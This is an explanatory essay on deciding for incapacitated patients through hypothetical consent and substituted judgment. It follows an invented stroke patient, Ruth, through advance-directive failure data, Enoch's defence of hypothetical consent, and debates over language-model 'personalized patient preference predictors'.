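# Counterfactual and simulated consent: deciding for an incapacitated person by asking what their past self would have wanted

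## Consent, incapacity and the substitutes for a person's own decision

Doctors ordinarily need a patient's agreement before they treat. When a coma, a stroke or advanced dementia makes agreement impossible, somebody else has to decide. Under the prevailing view in law and medical ethics, that person should ask what the patient would have chosen. Hypothetical consent is consent that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. The judgment about what the patient would have chosen usually comes from a surrogate, a person, most often a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. Researchers have also proposed using statistical predictors and, more recently, language models built from the patient's own words. Such a model stands in for the patient's past self, the person as they were at an earlier time, with the beliefs and values they had then.

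### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts open a sleeping stranger commits a serious assault, but the same cut is ordinary medicine if the patient agreed to it that morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that many philosophers credit consent with moral "magic" for this reason. According to *Consent in Clinical Research*, a person who consents communicates an intention that someone else's treating them in a certain way should not wrong them, and the consent is valid when it succeeds in waiving their right against that treatment. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021) describes consent from the other party's side, as a release from a duty.

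In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consent* (1998), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives five conditions for valid consent. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and choose voluntarily, and what they agree to must be acceptable (an agreement to become a slave is not binding). In medical ethics, most of these conditions fall under the term "informed consent".

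Refusal has at least as much force as consent. A capable Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, even if she had agreed to it several times before, and her doctors must accept her refusal. A capable person's present decision therefore overrides every earlier one, and people look to the past only when there is no present decision.

Consent also needs an outward sign, though it can be slight. A patient who watches the nurse pick up a needle and holds out an arm has consented without speaking. Simmons allows that even silence can count as consent if the silent person is making a choice in a clear situation, free of coercion. An unconscious patient's silence is not consent because the patient is not making a choice.

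### Who can decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that clinicians once treated capacity as something a person had or lacked for all decisions, but now assess it for one decision, at one time, in one setting. For example, someone whose medication makes her drowsy may decide well between doses. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to choose between two simple treatments at home but become confused by the same choice in an unfamiliar hospital ward.

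Most theorists judge a patient's capacity to decide by whether she can understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason about the options and express a choice. Appreciation is the least obvious of these abilities. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrene who could repeat back that her surgeons wanted to amputate her feet and why, but who then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. All these abilities come in degrees, but the judgment of capacity is yes or no, because someone has to have final authority over the decision. Neither a diagnosis of mental illness nor a choice the doctors dislike settles whether a patient has capacity.

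An unconscious person has none of the four abilities and so can neither give nor refuse consent. Some stroke patients may understand, appreciate and reason but have no way to show it, not even by blinking. They too lack capacity, since nobody can learn what they have decided, but they may still have a current decision of their own. If doctors find any reliable way to communicate with such a patient, they should use it instead of guessing.

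Incapacity does not let anyone off deciding. To leave a ventilator running is a decision, and so is to switch it off.

### The usual order of substitutes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out what it calls the orthodox view. On this view, the surrogate should honour the patient's advance directive if there is one. An advance directive is a set of instructions the patient gave while capable, for use after losing capacity. Without a directive, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, based on evidence of their past choices and values. If that evidence is missing, or if the patient never had capacity, the surrogate should use the best interests standard, which means choosing what is best for the patient.

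The order rests on how doctors treat capable patients. They defer to a capable patient even when they think she is choosing badly, so respect for her autonomy already outranks concern for her welfare. The orthodox view keeps that ranking after she loses capacity. Philosophers use the term "precedent autonomy" for the authority of a person's earlier, capable decisions over their later, incapable self.

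*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains substituted judgment with the case of a surrogate who must say whether doctors should start dialysis for a patient in a coma. If the patient loathed hospitals and had often said that he would rather die early than live attached to a machine, substituted judgment would favor refusing dialysis. The best interests standard, as courts and doctors have traditionally applied it, starts from what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities, and might well favor starting dialysis.

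Substituted judgment and best interests overlap, because what is good for a person depends in large part on what that person cares about. A careful judgment of best interests therefore also has to reconstruct the patient's point of view. The surrogate must follow the reconstructed choice under substituted judgment, but under best interests it is only one consideration, and the surrogate may overrule a wish that would wreck everything else the patient values.

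### Why directives so often fail

Predictors and simulations are needed largely because most people leave no clear instructions. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults, conducted in September 2025, in which 31% had a living will or other directive. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites an older meta-analysis of 150 US studies, covering nearly 796,000 people, which found that 36.7% had some kind of directive.

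The share of Americans with a directive rises steeply with age, which these averages don't show. In the Pew survey it was 44% among people in their sixties, 64% among people in their seventies and about eight in ten among those older. Directives may be far less common among older people elsewhere. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a rate of 11.1% in its sample.

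Advance directives are mostly uncommon in intensive care, where they are needed most. Amacher, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in advance directives and their clinical translation*, examined the records of 5,242 patients who had spent more than two days in two Swiss intensive care units and found that only 313 (6.0%) had a directive. Rates vary widely by region. A review by Baumann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, cites a study of almost 13,000 patients in 36 countries, in which 49% of the North Americans had a directive, compared with 13% in Central Europe, about 4% in Asia and none in the African units.

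Staff also need to have the directive when they treat the patient. For almost a quarter of the Swiss patients with a directive, staff learned of it only after admission. According to Baumann and colleagues, 293 intensive care patients at one German hospital said they had a directive, but the hospital had only 93 of these directives on file. Staff do not always follow directives, either. In the Swiss units, 48 of the 313 patients received care that went against their written instructions.

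An advance directive may not describe the situation the patient ends up in. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* (Alonso, Dörr and Szabo, 2017) examined the files of 143 patients who died in a stroke unit in Mannheim between 2011 and 2014. Families reported that 42 of them had signed a directive, and the unit had 35 of the documents. Only 16 of the 35 described circumstances that matched what had happened to the patient.

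The main problem was the clause stating when the directive applied. Twenty-one directives were to take effect in a terminal condition or once the patient was dying, but in the first days after a stroke the doctors often could not tell whether the patient was dying. Seventeen named permanent unconsciousness or irreversible coma, but none of those patients met that description. "Permanent brain damage" fitted nine of the ten patients who had chosen it. Nearly all the patients who had not gone to a notary had used a standard form, and only one patient in the whole group had added anything about his own illness.

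The study by Alonso and colleagues is small. They judged the fit afterwards from the files and looked only at patients who died, so their figures do not cover people who survive a stroke with severe disabilities. Some evidence suggests that directives serve survivors no better. *Advance directives, proxy opinions, and treatment restrictions in patients with severe stroke* describes 49 incapacitated Dutch patients, only one of whom had a directive available. It adds that people often write directives with very specific situations such as coma in mind, and a directive written for coma does not describe a patient who is awake but cannot speak. *To bill or not to bill* reports a similar problem in German nursing homes, which found residents' documents meaningful for a decision about hospital transfer in only about half of cases.

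Directives also fail partly because of how clinicians read them. A phrase like "no prospect of recovery" leaves much to the reader's judgment. Baumann and colleagues describe a study of 477 deaths in a German intensive care unit, where clinicians had set aside half of the directives because the patient's condition did not seem to meet the stated criteria. When researchers reviewed the records, they found that 89% of the patients with directives had met them.

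Better forms and filing would help with some of this, but Shalowitz and colleagues point out that no directive can give clear instructions for every clinical situation. Somebody will still have to work out what the patient would have said. Surrogates can sometimes draw on past conversations. In the Pew survey, 66% of parents aged 65 and over said they had told their adult children what medical care they would want, though only half of the younger adults with a parent that age recalled hearing it. Lin and Horowitz did not match parents with their own children, so the gap may partly reflect who answered. Relatives who predict a patient's choices in hypothetical scenarios are still wrong about a third of the time, which is much of the reason for the interest in other methods.

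### Actual, hypothetical and simulated consent

A man who needs a hernia repaired gives actual consent when he listens to the surgeon, asks about the risks and signs the form. This consent is an event that takes place on a particular date, in front of a witness.

An ambulance brings in an unidentified cyclist who is unconscious and bleeding internally. The surgeons operate on the ground that she would have agreed if she had been able to. This is hypothetical consent, a claim about what she would have done, not anything she did. The surgeons may have little evidence for it beyond the fact that most people would want the operation and nothing suggests that she is an exception. Hospitals often call this "presumed consent", which is ambiguous. It can mean that she presumably did consent, which is false, or that she presumably would have, which is very likely true.

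A hospital would obtain simulated consent if it trained a language model on the emails and past medical choices of a man in a coma, asked the model whether to start dialysis and got the answer "yes". *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a tool, called the personal predictor or P4. Its best-known predecessor, the population predictor or P3, infers a patient's preference from the preferences of similar people. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a paper by proponents of the P4, compares it to a "digital psychological twin" of the patient. They are describing a tool they would like to see built, and the questions about it are worth asking even if no hospital has one.

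Simulated consent differs from hypothetical consent, though the two are easily confused. A model can output "yes" to dialysis when the man would have refused it. Whether he would have agreed, if there is a fact about this at all, does not depend on the model's output. The output is evidence of what he would have said, and it may be bad evidence. Treating it as permission requires inferring his likely answer from the output, and then inferring from that answer that it is permissible to act. A more accurate model strengthens only the first inference.

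### Ruth

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71. A stroke has left her unable to communicate, and she breathes through a tube. Her doctors give her a 25% chance of ever speaking with her family again. She left no advance directive. She wrote in an email at 58 that she would not want to live unable to talk, but at 69 she accepted a hard course of treatment. Her daughter has to tell the doctors whether to continue treatment and is unsure what her mother would want.

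Ruth lacks capacity for this decision because she cannot express a choice, whatever she may still understand. With no directive to follow, her daughter must try substituted judgment, and she could argue in good faith for either answer. The email is about a life without speech, but it does not mention a one-in-four chance of getting speech back. The treatment at 69, eleven years later, suggests that Ruth would put up with a good deal to go on living, but it does not show that she would do so for a life in which she might never talk.

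A model trained on Ruth's emails and records could produce an answer in seconds. Anyone who meant to rely on it would first have to decide:

- whether the fact that Ruth would have agreed can justify anything that the doctors do to her now;
- how to word the question, since "Would you want to live unable to talk?" and "Would you take a 25% chance of talking again?" may get different answers;
- which Ruth to ask: the woman of 58, the woman of 69 or the woman she was on the day before the stroke;
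- what to build the model from, and how to test it when Ruth cannot say whether it is right;
- how much the simulated Ruth may learn and think over before she answers;
- how much weight her answer should have beside her daughter's judgment and Ruth's own interests as she is now.

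## Whether hypothetical consent can justify treating someone

Hardly anyone would object if surgeons justified operating on the unconscious cyclist by saying that she would have agreed. But philosophers have argued for half a century over whether this is a good justification. If it is not, even a perfect prediction of what Ruth would have said about her breathing tube might have no bearing on what her doctors are permitted to do.

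### Dworkin's objection

The best-known doubt about hypothetical consent comes from political philosophy. John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own place in society. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract.

Dworkin was writing about contracts. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, carries the objection over to consent. In steps, it runs:

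1. Consent makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible because the person exercises a power over her own rights.
2. A power of this kind has its effect only when the person exercises it.
3. Someone who would have consented, but did not, has not exercised it.
4. So the fact that she would have consented cannot make the act permissible in the way that consent does.

On this view, hypothetical consent cannot justify treating someone in the way actual consent can, because the person never gave it.

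The argument shows only that "she would have agreed" is not a weaker form of actual consent. The surgeons may have some other justification for treating the cyclist, such as the fact that she will die if they do nothing, so it does not follow that they wrong her.

Enoch also sets out a different objection, common in the literature, that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification. The cyclist would presumably have agreed because she wants to live, is afraid of dying and has people and projects she cares about. But those are already good reasons to operate. If the operation is permissible because she would have agreed, and she would have agreed for those reasons, then those reasons make it permissible.

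Together the objections create a dilemma. If hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because it engages the person's will, Dworkin's objection applies, since she never exercised her will. If it is supposed to matter because she has good reasons to agree, those reasons can justify treating her on their own.

### Ideal, counterfactual and dispositional consent

Writers use "hypothetical consent" for several different things. Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three:

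- Ideal consent is what fully rational people would agree to.
- Counterfactual consent, in his narrow sense of the word, is what real people could or would have agreed to if somebody had pressed them for an answer.
- Dispositional consent is what real people would have agreed to if they had been able.

A philosopher appeals to ideal consent when she argues that a citizen who rejects the state's authority would accept it if he were rational. A man relies on counterfactual consent when he takes his neighbour's ladder because she would have lent it to him. The cyclist's surgeons rely on dispositional consent.

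Simmons thinks that only dispositional consent can justify an arrangement by consent. On his view, appeals to the other kinds try to show that an arrangement is best or acceptable, whatever anyone agrees to. Ideal consent is the clearest example. If every rational person would accept an arrangement, the case for it rests on whatever makes it rational to accept, and the actual citizen's opinions play no part.

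The ladder is a harder case because the neighbour's attitudes do matter there, but the man could have knocked on her door and asked. Enoch mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would still resent your taking it without asking. The surgeons have not passed up a chance to ask, because the cyclist cannot answer.

A simulation of Ruth could provide evidence of dispositional consent, meaning what she would have agreed to, if its makers restore only her ability to answer. If they also make the simulation calmer, better read and more consistent than Ruth ever was, they move towards ideal consent and learn less about Ruth.

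### Enoch's reply

Enoch concedes that hypothetical consent often cannot replace actual consent, but he argues, mostly from cases, that it sometimes matters. In one case, two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion to survive. One would have consented. The other is a Christian Scientist who, in Enoch's example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Neither patient is consenting or refusing, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. He is not certain that doctors must withhold the blood from the Christian Scientist, but he is quite sure that there is some moral difference between the two patients. The natural way to describe that difference is that one would have agreed and the other would not.

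The difference might be one of welfare. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not transfuse such a patient, it is because surviving that way would be bad for him. Enoch disagrees, because the Christian Scientist could admit that she would be better off alive and still believe that she must not accept the blood.

He answers the charge of idleness with a comparison from science. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process depends only on the substance dissolving, then solubility explains the process better than any one structure does, even though some structure always underlies it. Similarly, a patient might have agreed to a transfusion out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her in all these cases, but not when she would have refused, then what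 matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

People have reasons for giving actual consent, and nobody thinks that the consent therefore adds nothing to the justification. The reasons behind hypothetical consent need not make it redundant either, although this does not prove that it matters. Enoch allows that this reply is weaker for ideal consent, because asking what someone would accept if he were rational may already amount to asking about the reasons.

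Enoch replies to Dworkin that whether hypothetical consent is as useless as hypothetical water depends on why people want actual consent. People want water because it quenches thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. Enoch identifies two concerns behind wanting actual consent, both of which are called autonomy.

Enoch calls one of them nonalienation, the concern that other people treat you in line with your deep commitments. To isolate it, he introduces a man who would refuse the transfusion as firmly as the Christian Scientist, but because he is terrified of needles. The man regards his fear as an affliction and would be glad to lose it, while the Christian Scientist endorses the convictions behind her refusal and wants to keep them. Enoch borrows here from Harry Frankfurt, who explained such differences by people's desires about their own desires. Transfusing the Christian Scientist,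 even while she is unconscious, attacks something close to the core of who she is, but transfusing the unconscious man does not.

Enoch considers other explanations of the difference between the two patients and rejects them. Their answers can't explain it, because both would give the same one. Rationality can't explain it either, since we can suppose that each would agree if fully rational. Gratitude afterwards also fails, because a religion might forbid accepting blood without regarding it as bad to have received it, and then the Christian Scientist could wake up content. Enoch admits that he has not ruled out every rival explanation.

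The other concern is sovereignty, or who has the say. Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. If she still refuses after he insists that it is his body and his life, she infringes his autonomy because she denies him the final say over what he eats, even though no deep commitment of his is at stake.

Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation because a person has her commitments whether or not she is awake to voice them. Doctors can act in line with them or against them even if she makes no decision. Sovereignty, however, requires that her decision settle the matter. If she has made no decision, doctors have none to defer to, and Dworkin's objection holds in full.

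Enoch's five cases show how the two concerns combine. In each, the question is whether doctors may give the patient a life-saving transfusion.

| Patient | Answer | Does a transfusion override the patient's say? | Does it go against the patient's deep commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious man afraid of needles | Refuses | Yes | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | No | Yes |
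| Unconscious man afraid of needles | Would refuse | No | No |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | Would agree | No | No |

Surprisingly, Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the unconscious man who fears needles, even though he would have said no. On this view, doctors could predict his answer correctly and still be wrong to simply obey it.

Proponents of the personal predictor, or P4, have accepted this. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* agrees that the tool should identify treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, not reproduce choices that come from irrational fear or weakness of will. This concedes more than it may seem to, because someone has to decide which of a patient's reactions are really hers before the tool can correct for fear.

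It also revives the suspicion that only deep commitments matter and hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch tests this with a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as any but would have given in and asked for the blood if he had been conscious. His commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts for it. Enoch finds the case unclear, but suspects that it differs from both the case of the steadfast believer and that of the patient with no objection. If so, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter.

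He adds that he no longer much cares if critics still want to say that commitments alone justify the treatment. But if they do, then "she would have consented" is shorthand for what she cared about, and "consent" is a misleading word for it.

### A capable person who refuses

People sometimes turn down the option that fits their commitments. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, the philosopher Ben Schwan describes Hugo, who has recently started a low-carb diet and is running late for a lunchtime talk. You offer to pick up his lunch and text him to ask whether he wants the salad or the hoagie. He replies, "the hoagie." Although the salad fits his diet better, it would normally be wrong to make sure that he gets it instead.

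A better prediction would not change this. Suppose that Ruth at 69, able to speak for herself, had refused the hard course of treatment, even though a flawless model of her values favoured it. Her doctors would have had to accept the refusal. In medicine, even very strong evidence of hypothetical consent does not outweigh a capable patient's hasty "no", as it sometimes should if hypothetical consent were just a weaker grade of consent.

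Enoch is less firm about this than medical practice is. He thinks it may be permissible to transfuse the conscious man who fears needles, but he is not sure. He is much firmer where sovereignty matters most. He holds that no claim about what a person would have agreed to can make sex permissible after she has refused, and that a dictatorship remains one even if it governs in perfect harmony with its subjects' deepest commitments.

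Enoch says only that sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient loses consciousness. That conclusion is too hasty for some patients. If the cyclist will wake in an hour and the operation can safely wait, the surgeons should wait and ask her. Waiting makes little sense unless her say still counts while she is unconscious. And a patient who wrote a clear advance directive has already exercised her authority. Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful when, as with Ruth, nobody can ask the patient and she has not already answered.

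Concerns about autonomy can remain after a patient loses capacity. Schwan notes that a standard textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, says that obligations to respect autonomy do not extend to people who cannot act autonomously enough, including incapacitated people. He thinks this makes capacity too strict a condition for those obligations. On his account, capacity matters because capable people usually choose in line with their commitments, so deferring to them tends to serve both nonalienation and sovereignty. When a patient lacks capacity, the two concerns are more likely to call for different decisions, but she may still have commitments that her doctors can respect or violate.

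### What a simulation adds

Suppose Ruth's daughter asks a model of her mother whether to continue treatment, and the model outputs "yes". We can understand that output in at least three ways: as evidence of what Ruth wanted, as part of what makes the treatment permissible, or as an exercise of Ruth's own authority.

The evidential reading is the most modest. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A model can help only with the question. Enoch similarly argues that people who ask "What would Jesus do?" can use the answer as a guide without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it.

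The output is evidence only if it depends on what Ruth cared about, so that it would probably have been different if she had cared about different things. There also has to be a fact about what she would have said, and some questions may have no determinate answer. And the model should add something beyond the records that went into it.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that hypothetical consent cannot justify treating someone. If Ruth's emails reveal her preference, her daughter should read the emails, which also show when Ruth wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the emails don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like Ruth. Marchegiani would rather build a search tool that finds the relevant passages and quotes them word for word.

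Her warning about gap-filling is sound, but the dilemma overlooks that evidence comes in degrees. Many small clues might together indicate what a person would have wanted, even if no single email does. Whether a model can combine such clues better than a relative can is an empirical question. In Ruth's case, the known evidence is one email and one medical decision, which her daughter can weigh without a machine.

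On the more ambitious reading, the "yes" is part of what makes it permissible to go on treating Ruth. Enoch's argument lends some support to the view that Ruth's hypothetical consent can play this role, but not to the view that a model's output can, since the output may be wrong. If Ruth would have refused, doctors who relied on the model in good faith might be blameless, like doctors who act on a faulty laboratory result. But they would still have treated her in a way she would have rejected, perhaps against her deepest commitments.

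Defending this reading would require a fact about what Ruth would have agreed to under suitable conditions, an argument that this fact helps make the treatment permissible, and a model reliable enough to reveal that fact. The model's output would then again be evidence, but of something that itself helps justify the treatment.

The boldest claim is that the simulation's output is Ruth's own decision. That would be true only if the simulation were Ruth or she had given it authority to speak for her. The P4's proponents describe it as a tool that gives surrogates information, and they do not claim that the model is the patient.

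Ruth could have given a model authority, much as people appoint a friend to make medical decisions for them. If she had signed a document at 69 telling her doctors to follow the model's output, its authority would come from her actual consent, and Dworkin's objection would not apply. In the original P4 proposal, Earp and colleagues would ideally have the patient's permission to use personal data. But a patient who lets them make a prediction from her emails has not told her doctors to follow it.

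The P4 cannot supply an authorisation that a patient never signed. Earp and colleagues want it to predict patients' preferences about how others decide for them, as well as about treatment. If it predicted that Ruth would have been happy to let a model decide, that would be useful evidence about her attitudes, but it would still be a prediction about a decision she never made.

### Autonomy or identity

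These distinctions help with a dispute over what personal predictors are for. In *It is not about autonomy*, the bioethicist Marco Annoni (2024) doubts that a prediction can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity. He also denies that respecting autonomy just means giving the patient the treatment they prefer. But he thinks the tools could honour a patient's unique identity and ease the burden on surrogates, and that these aims are enough to justify using them.

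Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, set out his main argument as a reduction to absurdity. If doctors can respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy by acting on her presumed values, they should be able to respect a capable patient's autonomy the same way. But then a doctor could secretly give a capable patient a placebo, as long as it suited her presumed values. That is plainly wrong, so acting on presumed values cannot be a way to respect autonomy.

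Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. A capable patient's current choices take priority, and deceiving her undermines those choices even if the deception fits her values. When a patient cannot choose, doctors should look to her advance directive and then to her more general values. They treat respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. A decision based on the patient's own values is less than full consent, but it respects her autonomy more than one based only on other people's view of her interests. They add that if only explicit, specific, first-person consent were enough, emergency treatment of unconscious patients and routine prescription renewals would violate autonomy.

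They have the stronger argument about the placebo. The capable patient is in Hugo's position because the decision is hers to make and the doctor has taken it from her. This implies nothing about a patient who currently cannot decide.

The spectrum is less convincing because it suggests that a prediction gives a patient part of what her consent would have given her, so that a good enough prediction would give her nearly all of it. If Enoch is right, even a perfect prediction brings her no closer to sovereignty, though it may serve nonalienation very well. Annoni is right about sovereignty, and Earp and colleagues are right that something else of value remains after a patient loses capacity.

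This criticism also applies to human relatives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, points out that physicians who understand autonomy as sovereignty should consider surrogates just as futile as algorithms.

Whether we call the remaining value "autonomy" or "identity" affects its priority over Ruth's welfare, even though under either label the daughter should look for a treatment that fits who Ruth was. The orthodox view ranks substituted judgment above best interests by extending the deference that doctors owe to capable patients, and that deference rests largely on sovereignty. If a simulated "yes" serves only nonalienation, or only honours Ruth's identity, it does not automatically inherit the same priority, so keeping the orthodox ranking requires a further argument.

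### Preference parrots

Starke and Jox (2024) go further than Annoni in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They worry that a model trained on a patient's writing might use the patient's favourite phrases to express opinions common in its general training data. A relative would then trust the answer because it sounded like the patient. They also note that models have given contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded, and that nobody would accept a human surrogate who did that.

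Those are worries about accuracy, and better models may resolve them. Their remark that language models do not seem capable of reasoning is already outdated. Starke and Jox have since helped build a machine-learning predictor themselves.

Starke and Jox argue on philosophical grounds that even a model that accurately predicted a patient's preferences would not respect her autonomy, since a decision can match her preference by pure chance. In their view, the decision-maker has to understand and apply the patient's own reasoning to respect her, which takes some shared history with her. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy.

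*The Enduring Promise* replies that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if nobody knows why. It adds that a model could point to reasons, such as an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live unable to communicate. His relatives could then judge for themselves how much the email matters.

Starke and Jox are right that how a decision is reached matters. A daughter who decided about her mother's ventilator by tossing a coin would not have respected her mother, even if the result matched what her mother wanted. But a daughter who consults a model because she has good grounds to think it tracks her mother's values is using it as she would use a box of her mother's old letters. Any respect shown is the daughter's, so the model does not need to be capable of respecting anyone.

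This answer works only as long as the daughter really decides, and Starke and Jox doubt that she would for long. They argue that if a model had a better record than relatives, it would be unrealistic to expect surrogates to be able, or allowed, to disregard it, and its predictions would in practice determine treatment. Unless Ruth had signed something authorizing this, her treatment would be determined without her authority.

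## Wording the question that the simulated self is asked

If a model's predictions may end up deciding Ruth's treatment, it matters what her daughter types into it. The obvious question is "What would you have wanted?", but that could mean any of these:

- What would Ruth choose if she regained capacity now?
- What did Ruth prefer, when she was last capable, for a condition like this one?
- What would a capable Ruth advise for herself as she now is?

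The question about her earlier preference concerns an attitude she really had, if she ever formed one, whereas the questions about choice and advice concern things she never did. Broström (2007) warns in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* against confusing preferences about hypothetical situations with hypothetical preferences. A healthy woman who says she would refuse a ventilator in an irreversible coma has an actual preference about an imagined situation. What she would choose if she briefly woke from the coma is a hypothetical preference, and it might be different.

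Researchers mostly ask people about conditions they are not yet in. A typical survey asks, "If you were in condition C, would you want treatment T?" Broström objects that researchers then treat the answers as though they showed what the patient would decide once she was in condition C. A predictor trained on such surveys has the same problem, because it predicts what people say in advance, even if its users believe they are asking what the patient would decide once in that condition.

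If Ruth never thought about having a stroke, she may have no earlier preference. Her daughter could instead ask what Ruth would have said if a doctor had raised the subject last month. This question is also hypothetical, but only modestly, since it changes Ruth's life only by adding one conversation.

Relatives may also wonder whether the patient will be glad afterwards. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this from the question of what she would decide, and points out that illness and treatment may change a person enough to make the answers differ. Ruth can tell her daughter that she is glad only if treatment continues and she speaks again. If she survives without speech, she may be sorry and have no way to say so, and if the doctors stop treatment, she will not be alive to ask.

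### What makes a counterfactual true

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. On the standard account, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we consider the possible situations most like the actual one among those where the "if" part holds. The counterfactual is true if the "then" part also holds in them. Philosophers call possible situations "possible worlds" and the most similar ones the "nearest".

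The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, because in the nearest situations where I strike it, the match is still dry and the room still contains oxygen. But we cannot hold every actual fact fixed, because one such fact is that the match never lit. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 how hard it is to say which facts should stay fixed without circular reasoning.

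Most theorists think that context helps determine which situation a counterfactual describes. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, and catapults if it is about his weapons. Ruth's daughter and doctor could disagree in the same way, even if they agree on every fact about Ruth, because they are imagining different situations. The daughter, thinking of how her mother bore the treatment at 69, says that Ruth would fight on, while the doctor, thinking of the email about life without speech, says that she would refuse.

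Adding a detail can also reverse the answer. Ruth might accept the ventilator, refuse it if told that she will probably never speak again, and accept it after all if also told that her first grandchild is due in the spring. If the question omits such details, a model has to assume something about them in order to answer, so omitting them does not make the question neutral.

### A Ruth who could answer would not be in Ruth's condition

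In 1979 Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, suffered massive brain damage during a hernia operation and was left on a respirator. He had discussed a similar case and agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator if the patient is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The judge asked what Fox would choose "if he became competent for a moment and consciously faced his afflictions", and concluded that he would choose to stop the respirator.

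Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, describes an objection by the philosopher Edward Wierenga. If Fox were able to consent, he would be conscious, and so neither deeply unconscious nor beyond hope. By his own stated view, the respirator should then stay on. Taken literally, the judge's question gets the opposite answer from the one Fox plainly intended. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, describe a version of the problem that fits Ruth. If a stroke patient were competent, she presumably would not have had the stroke, and healthy people do not choose to take stroke medication.

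The court in the Karen Quinlan case, which Fox had been discussing, tried to avoid this by imagining the patient "miraculously lucid for an interval" with her prognosis unchanged. That helps, but a man who had miraculously become lucid might beg his doctors to keep him alive in case it happened again. Fox had never said anything about that situation.

The philosopher Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It consists of explaining a claim with a statement of the form "if A were so, then B" while overlooking that if A were so, that could change whether the claim is true. For example, a man who knows nothing about his illness has good reason to read about it. Suppose our theory is that he has a reason to do whatever he would want to do if he were fully informed. If he were fully informed, he would have nothing left to look up, so the theory implies that he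 has no reason to read. In Ruth's case, adding the capacity to answer may remove the condition that the question is about.

The usual fix is to ask the imagined person what should happen to the actual one. In 1986, Peter Railton explained a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Michael Smith later contrasted following an ideal self's example with taking its advice. He described a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. A perfectly calm version of the player would shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave the court.

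Nagasawa repairs substituted judgment in much the same way, following an earlier proposal by Deborah Barnbaum. He asks whether Fox, in the nearest possible world where he can consent, would agree to stopping the respirator in the actual world. The conscious Fox is then forming a view about his unconscious self in another world, so his remarks about hopeless cases apply directly.

This deals with the logical problem. Broström thinks the objection was never very serious and that a few clarifications would answer it. But under the advice wording, the healthy Ruth who advises about the woman in the bed has never felt the tube or lived without speech, and she may judge that life more harshly than someone living it would. A briefly lucid Ruth would at least know how that life feels.

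### How much "if she were competent" leaves open

A harder problem is that the standard wording barely describes the imagined situation. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the patient would have decided* that substituted judgment requires the surrogate to imagine the patient as competent but doesn't specify how competent, or what else to imagine about her outlook and circumstances. Ruth might decide differently if she were tired, muddled and only just competent than if she were at her sharpest.

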